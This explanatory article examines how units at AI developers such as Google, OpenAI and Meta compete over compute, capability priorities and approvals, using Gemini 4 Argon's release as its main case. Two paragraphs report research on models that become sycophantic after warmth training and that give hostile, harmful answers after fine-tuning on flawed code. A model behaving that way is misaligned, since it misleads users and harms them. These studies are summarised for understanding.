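# Internal disputes over capability priorities at large AI developers and their effect on model releases

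## How a large company decides what a model should be good at and when to release it

Companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI build general-purpose AI models, which learn from large amounts of text, code, images and other data and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. A frontier model performs at or near the best level available at the time. A company's flagship is its strongest public model, and most companies sell smaller, cheaper models beside it. These companies have many units, each with its own leader, goals and budget. A research lab trains the model, a cloud division sells access to it, product groups build it into search engines and chat apps, a safety team tests it and a finance department tracks spending. No company can improve every ability at once, so someone has to choose a capability priority, the ability the company will improve first. Units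 quarrel over that choice. How far these quarrels explain late or disappointing releases is disputed, partly because the companies deny much of what their own employees tell reporters.

Gemini 4 Argon, a Google flagship model, is a convenient example to follow from planning to release because several of its dates are public. In Google's Gemini family, the small, fast models are called Flash, and the large ones were called Pro until Argon, which is larger still. Kavukcuoglu (2026), the head of Google's research lab, Google DeepMind, announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026, and Google opened it to developers and paying users on 13 October. Google has disclosed less about Argon's earlier stages, but its technical leaders have described how they work on Gemini models in general.

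### From plan to public

A company first decides what its next model should do better. In 2026, Google chose coding. Shao (2026), drawing on reports by the Wall Street Journal and The Information, writes in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that the company had been moving researchers' time and compute towards coding since the start of the year. (Compute means the chips and chip time available for experiments, training and serving, which is running a finished model to answer users' requests.) By April Google had a coding "strike team", with co-founder Sergey Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved. Brin's reason, he told staff, was that better coding was a step towards AI that improves itself.

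A cloud division usually wants coding ability too, because businesses pay for it. The people who run a consumer app care more about quick, direct answers and decent prose. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that Google marketed Argon to app users on those grounds, promising fewer clichés and less repetition. The finance department wants a model that is cheap to run, whatever its strengths.

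Researchers then test ideas at small scale, because a full training run costs too much to use as a test. Four of Gemini's technical leaders described this process in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a conversation recorded around May 2026 and transcribed by The Transcript Desk. Many people run small experiments and present the results, and the group combines the promising ones. "Reality is a great way to get people to agree," one of them remarked. Experiments can settle questions of technique, such as whether a method improves coding, but they can't show whether coding matters more than video. The lab controls this stage almost entirely, and other units influence it mainly through how compute is divided.

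Pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, is expensive enough to involve finance and the chief executive. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, estimates that a single frontier run costs up to $400 million before researchers' pay, according to 鲍's *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, a Chinese-language account of Bloomberg's reporting on Argon. The company also commits to a model size at this stage, which drives the cost of serving the model. A lab head who wants the highest scores and a finance chief who wants healthy margins have good reason to argue before the run starts, because afterwards the most they can do is train a smaller model to imitate the big one. It is unclear how long this stage took for Argon. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* includes a July 2026 statement that Google's team was already building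 the next generation, but this is only a rough marker.

Post-training shapes the model's behaviour and strengthens chosen abilities. Product groups ask for the most at this stage, because changes take fewer resources than in pre-training and the groups already have complaints from their users. The Gemini leaders described product use as a source of improvements to the model, much as user behaviour has long helped improve Search. Their host, a DeepMind colleague, told them that merging a new ability into a single model looked like "a very difficult juggling act", with adjustments to make up for losses elsewhere.

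Employees start using the model after post-training or while it is still under way. Tulsee Doshi, head of Gemini products at DeepMind, told Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, that employees had tested Argon "in recent weeks", many of them on their hardest coding and research problems. Google later published results from this period. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a summary of the company's own post, reports that Google's engineers submitted over 35% more code through AI agents and withdrew nearly a third fewer changes, and that the Chrome team finished months of restructuring in weeks. Google chose which results to publish, and the volume of submitted code is a weak measure of its value.

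Employees' opinions were more mixed than those figures. According to 鲍, some with access told Bloomberg that Argon did well on benchmarks (standard tests) but worse in their daily coding, especially in designing the visible parts of apps and websites. Another employee, who was familiar with the model's development, said there was broad consensus inside the company that Argon was at the frontier. Google called the criticism inaccurate. Internal use is meant to catch gaps between test scores and real work, but employees with access to Argon disagreed about whether there was one.

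A company like Google differs from a young lab most in product integration. Google is fitting AI into Search, Maps, YouTube and other services, so many parts of the company help prepare each launch, which often leads to delays, according to Perfil's *Google retrasa el lanzamiento de Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The head of an established service has little to gain from a model that is cleverer but slower, or that breaks something people use every day. Google has still managed simultaneous launches. Goldman (2025), in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*, noted that the previous flagship generation reached Search on its first day.

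Of the tests and approvals a model must pass before it reaches users, safety tests are the best documented. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff check a new frontier model against "critical capability levels" before its first release outside the company. These are thresholds at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm, for instance by helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. After each later post-training run, staff check whether the model has changed enough to need the full assessment again. Small private releases to trusted testers may go ahead without that assessment if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the risk. The framework does not identify who sits in that function. Employees can use a model before outside testers do, because for misuse risks Google requires its deployment safeguards only when the model is released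 outside the company.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group can therefore slow a release by recommending more tests, but it cannot stop one by itself. The executives who can stop a release are also responsible for the launch date. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

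In a staged release, selected users get the model before the public does. Google began offering this kind of access on 2 September through its Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes as limited access for governments and trusted partners. On 30 September, Google released Argon only to a group of cybersecurity defenders. It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release, and it gave no date for a public release, according to Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as announced in Kavukcuoglu's second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

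Releasing a model in stages gives several units part of what they want. The safety team gets reports from a small group of users before the wider release, and the chief executive can announce the model before every product group is ready. The cloud division got a low introductory price of $2 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and finance got an end date of 30 November, after which the price would double.

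### Many products or one

At Google, Gemini underlies Search, Maps, Gmail and Chrome, each with more than a billion users. Many managers therefore have a legitimate say in what the model should do, and a bad release could damage businesses that were profitable long before Gemini. Those businesses also make a late release less damaging. According to 鲍, Google told Bloomberg that use of its AI products had kept growing even though it had not released a new Pro model since February.

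OpenAI's main product is the model itself, and it has no older search business whose managers must agree to a launch. It also has less other business to rely on when a flagship model is late, because the delay holds up its main product. It differs from companies with older businesses only in degree, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been building their own products, including coding agents. Outsiders know less about how OpenAI sets its capability priorities than about how it approves a release.

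Like Google, Meta has its own consumer apps, including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In 2025 its chief product officer, Chris Cox, divided its AI work between a products team, responsible for the assistant and for features in the apps, and a unit called AGI Foundations, responsible for the Llama models and for reasoning, multimedia and voice. In a memo obtained by Axios and reported in *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, Cox said the aim was to give each team more ownership "while minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". He thus conceded that some dependencies would remain. Under any structure, a products team can't ship an assistant that is better than the model it receives.

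### Measuring release pace

Release pace is how often a company releases models of a given class and how closely it keeps to the dates it announced. The simplest measure is the time between flagships. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and opened Argon to the public on 13 October 2026, 329 days later. If the February Pro model counts as a flagship, the gap is about eight months, so the figure depends on which models the company or its critics call flagships.

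Slippage is the gap between a model's announced release date and its actual one. In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised the next major model for June. If Argon counts as that model, it came 105 days after the end of June. If he meant Gemini 3.5 Pro, as most people assumed, slippage can't be calculated because Google dropped that model. The measure also puts companies that announce dates at a disadvantage, since those that don't can't be recorded as late. Google announced no date for Argon's public release.

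The time from internal use to public access comes closest to separating research from what happens afterwards, because employees can only use a model that already works. It is also the hardest measure to obtain. The date employees first got Argon is not public, but Doshi's reference to "recent weeks" on 30 September, plus the 13 days until public release, gives a minimum of several weeks.

These measures can give opposite results for the same company. While its flagship was late, Google released four Flash models in 106 days, the last two only three weeks apart. Shao gives several reasons. Flash models take far less compute to modify than Pro models, so several teams can test different approaches in parallel. Customers also wanted cheap models, and traffic through Google's model interfaces rose from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute in one quarter while compute remained in short supply.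 A model that serves more requests per chip is easier to justify to the finance department when chips are scarce.

The small models also benefit from work on large ones. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a large "teacher", and the Gemini leaders said that each new Flash tended to beat the previous generation's Pro. Rapid progress on small models can therefore delay a lab's next flagship by raising the standard it has to meet. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google discarded internal candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash.

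A late release is therefore poor evidence of slow research. In September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed about 74% of runs on DeepSWE, a test of changes to existing software. This matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and Flash cost an average of $2.36 a task, compared with $11.84 for Opus. Google's coding research was clearly progressing even though its flagship model was not out. A model that the lab considers ready may also fail a release condition. OpenAI, for example, scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over security issues, Mills notes. Sometimes, though, a release is late because the model isn't good enough. Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources attributed the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro to weak capabilities, especially in coding.

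### What outsiders can know

Dated announcements are the firmest evidence, though mostly of when models were released. Companies write them to sell their models and choose which comparisons to include. Even so, Reuters pointed out that Argon trailed its rivals on two of the four coding benchmarks in Google's own release. Announcements seldom cover abandoned candidates, and documentation can come out after the model it describes. In April 2025 a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the latest Gemini had gone through pre-release testing, but the company had not then published the safety document that outsiders would need to check this.

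Executives speak to investors, customers and their own staff at once, which pushes them towards confidence. Their statements are most useful when they can be checked. Kavukcuoglu said on stage in September that Gemini 4 was near, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. The announcement followed a week later. Pichai's June date turned out to be wrong. Kavukcuoglu also said at the September event that Google was certain always to be at the frontier, a claim no one can check.

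Leaked memos, such as Cox's at Meta or Brin's on coding, record what a leader told staff before anyone knew how things would turn out. But leaders write memos to persuade, and people leak them for their own reasons. A memo is good evidence that a company intended to change its priorities, but not that the change worked.

Unnamed employees are often the only sources on disputes between units. They see their own unit best, and those whose project lost resources have more reason to call a reporter than those whose project won. Anonymity protects them from retaliation but also keeps readers from judging what they could have seen. A company's denial doesn't settle the matter, since the company has its own interests. Agreement between outlets may not settle it either. Mills and 鲍 both relay Bloomberg's report of employees' doubts about Argon, so all three accounts rest on the same interviews.

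## Why teams' demands conflict inside one model

A trained model is a single set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The same weights write software, draft emails and refuse to help with a cyberattack, so a team that wants better coding has to change the model that everyone else is using. Teams therefore compete for the compute, data and staff that go into the model, and one team's changes can damage what another has achieved. Money does more to relieve the shortages than to limit this damage, and even the shortages ease slowly. Google's computing supply in 2026, for example, reflected choices Pichai had made in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026).

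### What the teams have to share

Compute has three uses. Serving brings in revenue now, training produces the next model, and experiments teach researchers how to build the one after that. Most companies don't disclose how they divide compute among these uses, so outsiders rely on estimates. The most detailed come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. The table takes each lab's total from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which uses the Nvidia H100 chip as its unit. The Google and Meta shares come from the group's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Anthropic's split comes from its breakdown of company spending.

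| Lab | Compute at the end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents (90% range) | What is known about the split |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | About half for research and training, half for serving |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | The lab and its models use about 46% of Google's working AI chips (32–67%) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | About 60% of compute spending on research and training, 40% on serving |
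| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | The lab uses about 52% of Meta's own working AI chips (33–81%) |

Epoch AI admits that the Google and Meta shares involve a lot of guesswork. Meta's lab competes for chips with the company's recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. In early 2025 Meta said most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than to generative AI. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Both statements can be true, because a small lab can have plenty of chips per person while advertising uses most of the total.

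A growing share of OpenAI's compute spending goes to serving models. In 2024 it spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and, according to reports that Epoch AI collected, $1.8 billion on serving. In 2025 it spent about $8 billion on each. Its researchers therefore had more compute than the year before but a much smaller share of the total. Anthropic's total is growing even faster. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its estimated compute bill for all of 2025 was about $6.8 billion, though the two figures may not cover quite the same costs.

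Most research compute never goes into a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. Even so, a manager who needs chips in a hurry can take them from experiments without affecting the next launch. In Bloomberg's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), former Google researcher Andrew Dai said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some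 people gave up their work as a result.

A pre-training run uses a planned number of tokens, so a larger share of code means a smaller share of something else, such as encyclopedias or novels. The pre-training team can lengthen the run to fit everything in, but then it needs more compute. It also has to decide most of the data mix before anyone can see the finished model.

In post-training, teams compete over tasks and rewards. Much of this stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A coding team can reward programs that pass tests, while a chat team usually has to reward answers preferred by people or by another model trained to imitate their judgements. Someone has to decide how many tasks of each kind the model practises and how much each reward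 counts. This stage also needs its own compute. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini before leaving Google in 2024, told Bloomberg that the company had devoted too little compute to post-training.

Researchers largely work on whatever gets them compute, so a company can change what they study without giving orders. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said some researchers at top labs work on language models because that is the labs' priority, even if their interests lie elsewhere. He said they get "the carrot of compute and promo" for joining the big training run and may have no chips if they don't. According to Dai, Google researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini.

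### When one ability helps or harms another

Teams would have little to argue about except timing if improving one ability improved all the others. Coding comes closest to this. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI developer Cohere pre-trained small models with and without code. Adding code improved programming, as expected, and also raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on general knowledge by up to 4.2%. But reasoning was best when about a quarter of the data was code, and general knowledge collapsed in models trained only on code. A coding team can fairly say that its data helps other teams up to a point, though that point may differ in a model hundreds of times larger.

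Gains in mathematics transfer less reliably. Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available models for their 2025 paper *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had not carried the gains over to other areas. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Training it to copy worked answers often reduced its general abilities, while reinforcement learning preserved them and improved its performance on some other tasks. Part of an apparent conflict between two abilities may therefore come from the training method, and a lab can sometimes settle an argument between teams by changing it.

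Training a model to be pleasant in conversation can make it less accurate. For the 2025 paper *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering medical questions and correcting false claims. They were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. A chat team that relied on those benchmarks would have reported a success, and the team responsible for health answers would have discovered the errors later.

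OpenAI met a version of this problem when Long Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, in work published in 2022. The model got worse at some reading and translation tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing some of the original pre-training data back in, but this used training that could have gone towards following instructions.

Training a model on one task can unexpectedly make it less safe on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the requests in the training data explained that the flawed code was for a security class. No company would deliberately train on such data, but a safety team still has good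 reason to ask for a say in what goes into a coding dataset, because it can't assume that the data will affect only coding.

Most of these experiments used small models or narrow training, so their exact figures probably don't carry over to a flagship model. But the experiments do explain why teams can disagree in good faith about side effects. Nobody knows how large the effects will be until someone has trained and tested the model, which also takes compute.

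### Combining the work of separate teams

A company can avoid some of these conflicts by letting each team train its own specialist model and then merging them. Cohere did this with Command A, a model for businesses described in a 2025 technical report. It first trained one general model to follow instructions. Separate teams then trained copies of that model to specialise in areas such as code, mathematics, safety and long documents. Cohere merged the copies by averaging their weights, repeated the process with specialists trained by reinforcement learning, and gave the merged model a final round of training on human preferences.

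Suppose a weight in the shared model starts at 1.0, and the coding team's training moves it to 1.4 while the chat team's moves it to 0.8. Averaging the two equally gives 1.1. The weight has then moved a quarter as far as the coding team moved it, and in the opposite direction from the chat team's change. Averaging still works surprisingly well because the specialist models started from the same weights and haven't moved far apart, and many weights that matter to one hardly matter to another. Cohere's merged model kept most of the specialists' gains.

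Merging lets teams work at the same time, on their own data, and replace their specialists without waiting for the others to retrain. The teams then argue over how much each specialist should count in the average, because raising coding's share from 20% to 40% leaves less for the others. Managers still have to agree on the starting model and on which tests a merge must pass.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents. An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools. DeepSeek then used the specialists to generate training examples for a single final model, a method called distillation. According to DeepSeek, the final model performed only slightly below the specialists in their own fields, and further reinforcement learning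 closed the gap. DeepSeek ran that last stage on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together, because a model trained on them one after another tends to forget the earlier ones.

The final model learns from examples rather than from averaged weights, so two specialist models can change the same weight in opposite directions without directly cancelling each other out. But each specialist needs its own compute, and someone has to decide how many examples each may contribute. In the last stage, the teams again share one set of rewards, which is where a chat team and a coding team are most likely to disagree.

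Newer methods are designed to reduce these losses. In ordinary distillation, the student model trains on polished answers from its teacher, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. Xiaomi's technical report on MiMo-V2-Flash, published in January 2026, describes a method in which the student generates an answer itself and the specialist model for that subject scores each token by how likely the specialist would have been to choose it. This gives the student detailed feedback on its own errors instead of a single score at the end. Z.ai used a related technique for GLM-5, released in 2026, to stop later stages of training from erasing the results of earlier ones.

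When a model learns from several teacher models, somebody must decide which teacher grades the answer to each request. A request from a user who is upset about losing a week's work and wants help recovering the files could go to the coding teacher or the chat teacher, and the two might reward quite different answers. A company can also sell a separate coding version instead of combining the models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-Codex in 2025. Each extra version needs its own testing and serving chips, so finance and safety teams have reasons to object.

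### What a bad split costs

A small example shows how much value a company can lose when managers divide compute badly. Suppose the company has ten units of compute to split between coding and chat. If coding gets *c* units, it is worth 2√*c* to the company, and chat, with the remaining 10 − *c* units, is worth √(10 − *c*). The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less value than the one before, and the 2 means that coding is worth twice as much as chat for the same compute.

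At the best split, moving a little compute from one side to the other no longer helps. Extra compute adds value at a rate of 1/√*c* in coding and 1/(2√(10 − *c*)) in chat. Setting these equal gives *c* = 4(10 − *c*), so *c* = 8. Coding gets eight units and chat gets two, for a total value of 5.66 + 1.41, or 7.07. An even split gives 4.47 + 2.24, or 6.71, about 5% less. A split of seven to three gives 7.02, less than 1% below the best.

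On these numbers a compromise sacrifices little, and a chief executive might reasonably give the chat team an extra unit to keep the peace. But suppose coding is useful only once it matches a rival's model, which takes eight units. Then seven units are as inadequate as five, and the company has paid for a coding model that loses customers to its competitor. Managers who believe in such a threshold will see a modest compromise as a waste, while colleagues who believe returns rise smoothly will think those managers unreasonable.

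Training for one ability can also affect another, which changes the best split. Suppose each unit of compute spent on coding also helps chat as much as a quarter of a unit spent on chat directly. The best split then gives all ten units to coding, for a total value of 7.91, compared with 7.66 for eight units to coding and two to chat. A fairly small amount of transfer is therefore enough to remove the case for giving chat its own compute. Real managers don't know these curves, and the people best placed to estimate them usually run the teams that want the compute.

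### Why the strongest case may not win

Economists studied that problem long before AI companies faced it. In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts started from the fact that executives depend on subordinates for information. Subordinates who care about a decision will spend time trying to sway it. Milgrom and Roberts used the term "influence activity" for effort that wins resources for a manager's own unit but doesn't produce anything. In the example above, if the head of chat persuades the chief executive that chat is worth as much as coding, the company splits its compute evenly. Chat's value then rises by 58%, from 1.41 to 2.24, while the company as a whole loses 5%. With a gain that large, even a great deal of lobbying would be worthwhile for chat.

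Milgrom and Roberts concluded that a company may do better to limit its executives' discretion, even if this sometimes leads to a worse decision, because people don't lobby against a fixed rule. Google had something like this before 2023. Researchers at Google Brain, one of the two labs that became Google DeepMind, received credits to buy chip time in an internal market where prices rose with demand. The system spared them much of the work of persuading a boss. But although colleagues pooled their credits, it still spread compute among many small projects, and a frontier model needs an enormous amount in one place.

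Jeremy Stein's 1997 paper *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* argues for leaving the decision to headquarters. Headquarters can move money from a weak project to a better one, which Stein called "winner-picking", whereas a bank can only refuse to lend to the weak one. Winner-picking creates value even when the total budget is fixed, if headquarters can rank the projects correctly. Ranking is easier when the projects are similar, because an executive who is too optimistic about all of them may still put them in the right order. In the example, moving from an even split to eight and two adds 5%, the same amount that was lost to lobbying.

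In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), Stein and David Scharfstein later described how the process goes wrong. In their model, a division manager can spend time on productive work or on becoming more expensive to replace, for instance by improving his or her prospects elsewhere. Managers of weak divisions give up less by neglecting their work, so they spend more time making themselves expensive to replace, and the chief executive has to pay them more to stay. The chief executive, who also answers to investors, would rather give them a larger budget than cash that he or she could use for other things. Weak divisions therefore get too much investment and strong ones too little.

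These theories only partly fit an AI lab. The fixed budget is realistic, since a company short of chips can't buy many more within a year. The assumption that each project earns separate returns is much less realistic. Stein could compare projects because each earned its own profit, but a better Gemini raises the income of both Google's cloud division and its consumer apps, and no accounting rule can determine exactly how much of that income the researchers earned. Lobbying is also hard to distinguish from work. A researcher who runs a quick experiment to impress the head of the lab may learn something useful from it, even if a slower project would have taught more.

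Scharfstein and Stein's theory predicts that companies will give managers of weak divisions bigger budgets in place of cash. AI labs seem to do this too, but often for their strongest teams. Anna Goldie, a former DeepMind researcher, told Bloomberg that Google had offered her more compute in the hope that she would drop her plans for a startup. She left anyway and raised $335 million with a co-founder. Researchers like her have good prospects elsewhere because their work is valuable, so giving them more compute may move chips towards good projects. It also favors researchers who can credibly threaten to leave over those who can't.

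### Google's dispute over chips

Google is the best-documented case. Its research lab, DeepMind, its cloud business and its search business all want its tensor-processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs itself. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," said Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher retired from the University of Washington. Google Cloud rents TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main rivals.

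Public figures give Cloud a strong case. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $24.8 billion, 82% more than a year earlier, and customers had signed up for a further $514 billion of work. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has also said that about half of its AI compute went to Cloud in 2025 and that a similar share would in 2026. Cloud's half includes chips that run Gemini for business customers, so DeepMind's share is not limited to the other half. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's research and models use about 35% of Cloud's half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. A chip that answers a bank's questions with Gemini could be counted as either Cloud's or DeepMind's, so each can cite figures that make it look short of compute.

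Google's leaders say that DeepMind comes first. Pichai told investors in July that the top priority was what Google needed "to compete at the frontier" (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). He added that the chips Google kept for cloud customers mostly ran Google's own models. For customers who wanted only the hardware, Google was increasingly looking at placing TPUs in the customers' own data centres or in other companies'. In a podcast interview published on 20 October, Pichai said that Google was "forgoing short-term revenues" at Cloud to support frontier research. In *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview, 龙 also reports Pichai's view that some scarcity helps researchers by pushing them to find more efficient methods. Pichai did not say how much revenue Google had given up or how much compute DeepMind had received, so outsiders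 cannot check his claim.

People who have worked at the lab describe a shortage of compute for research. Dai noticed in 2025 that Gemini couldn't tell from a photograph who was winning a board game, and he wanted to build models that understand images better. He concluded that he would never get enough compute for this at Google and left to found a company. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that researchers sometimes felt they were losing chips to paying customers. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* and The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* later described similar frustration, but both rely on CNBC's reporting. Several of the people who spoke on the record now run startups and have an interest in making Google sound like a poor place for ambitious research. Google responded that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process"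 for directing compute to its most important priorities.

There is less evidence of an open quarrel between the two units. In *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report from August 2026, Cai cites one unnamed source on tensions over TPUs between DeepMind and senior Cloud leaders. The source said the Cloud leaders expected Kavukcuoglu's promotion to ease these tensions. Another source said he had already been DeepMind's main contact with Cloud. Two sources also linked Google's neglect of coding to scarce compute and disagreements among Gemini's leaders. Google declined to comment on these claims.

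Cai's reporting also suggests that authority at Google is less centralised than in the economists' account of a single headquarters. Pichai sets the order of priority, but one source said that Brin, who has no executive title, has used his standing as co-founder to steer resources towards the areas he favours. Kavukcuoglu runs DeepMind and is also Google's chief AI architect, responsible for putting Gemini into the company's products. He may understand the research and product sides better than anyone else, but he is not neutral in disputes between them.

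Accounts differ on which unit won. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis concluded in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* (2026) that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had won, and it expected Cloud's revenue to grow faster as a result. Pichai's account in October was nearly the opposite. Neither is strong evidence, since SemiAnalysis inferred its answer from events and Pichai had a reputation to defend. Cloud's growth doesn't settle the question either, because Cloud could have grown by 82% and still turned customers away. Google did limit some customers. In June it capped Meta's use of Gemini because demand had outrun capacity, and Meta told its staff to use fewer tokens, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*. But the cap applied to serving the model, and it would have made sense whether the missing chips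 had gone to researchers or had never existed.

Pichai and the frustrated researchers may both be right. DeepMind can have first claim on Google's chips while most of its researchers have too few, because training and improving Gemini uses so much of the lab's share. Dai said that the pool of chips Google still keeps for individual researchers shrinks whenever the company trains a large model. His image project could have lost its chips to the next Gemini even if Google had rented no chips to Anthropic.

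## The view that too many units and approvals slow releases

A lab that gets all the chips it wants can still release its model late, because other units have to prepare for the launch and approve it. Some Google researchers have long thought that the company has too many of these units. Noam Shazeer helped build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, in 2021, and left when the company was slow to turn it into a product. He reportedly wrote an anonymous memo, later leaked, calling Google too bureaucratic, slow and risk-averse to beat smaller rivals. Google brought him back in 2024, and he helped lead Gemini until he left for OpenAI in June 2026. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, Kahn (2026) found that current and former DeepMind staff still thought the criticism was valid and routinely described the culture as bureaucratic.

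Four of the people who spoke to Cai said that bureaucracy made Google slower than its rivals to release models. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported, drawing on ten current and former employees, that the number of units involved had delayed launches. Siegler's *Google (Again) Clearly Needs to Unite Their AI Clans* quotes a former employee as saying that getting every department's leaders to move in the same direction was like trying to "boil an ocean".

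Kathy Korevec, who ran Jules, one of Google's coding tools, until she moved to OpenAI in April 2026, made the complaint under her own name. By then working for a competitor, she wrote on X that at Google she had often seen "smart teams solving similar problems in slightly different ways", and she blamed the system rather than a lack of talent. Her post appears in The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

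The critics can also point to Google's own actions. Its leaders merged the company's two AI labs in 2023 after a poor start with the chatbot Bard, put Kavukcuoglu in charge of getting Gemini into products in 2025, and began merging coding tools in 2026. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they declared a "code red", which Bloomberg described as a useful way to cut through bureaucracy and internal competition. One employee said that racing in AI had since become the company's normal state, and an emergency that never ends probably does little to speed up ordinary procedure.

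In Kahn's account, Alphabet's defenders reply that a company with billions of users and large profits to protect can't take the risks that OpenAI and Anthropic take. They have a point, but the benefit of slow approvals is harder to measure than the delays, because nobody can count the bad launches that those approvals prevented.

### How one late condition holds up a launch

Critics argue that each unit with a stake in a model can add a release condition, and the launch must wait until every condition is met. Suppose there are six conditions: a safety assessment, a security test, a legal review, and approval from Search, Cloud and finance. If each has a 0.9 probability of being met on time, and a delay in one doesn't change the probability of a delay in another, the probability that all six are met on time is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

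If a launch depends on six units, and each independently meets its deadline 90% of the time, the launch will be late almost half the time. With twelve units, the chance of launching on time falls to 28%. For a launch that depends on six units to have a 90% chance of being on time, each unit would have to meet its deadline about 98% of the time.

The length of the delay depends on whether the units work at the same time. Suppose a late unit always takes an extra 30 days. A single unit then adds three days on average. Six units working in parallel add 14 days on average and never more than 30, because their delays overlap. If each unit starts only after the previous one has finished, the average rises to 18 days and the worst case to 180. A very long delay therefore requires sequential approvals, a much longer hold-up at one unit, or some other cause.

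Rework makes the problem worse. A change that Search asks for could weaken the model's coding or trigger a new safety assessment. In the extreme case, any late condition sends the model back to all six units for another round, and the launch needs almost two rounds on average (1/0.53).

But the conditions are not independent, because all six units examine the same model. If the model writes poor code, Cloud will object on behalf of its customers and finance will doubt that anyone will pay for it. Without independence, the probability that all six units are on time can be anywhere from 0.4, if no two are ever late together, to 0.9, if they are always late together.

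A plausible case lies between these limits. Suppose the model is good enough on the planned date with probability 0.92, and no unit approves it if it isn't. If it is good enough, each unit finishes on time with probability 0.978. Each unit is therefore on time 90% of the time, but all six are on time only about 81% of the time (0.92 × 0.978⁶). The launch is late in 19 cases out of 100, and in eight of those the model isn't good enough. In those eight cases, an employee in one of the waiting units would see six missing approvals and might well blame bureaucracy.

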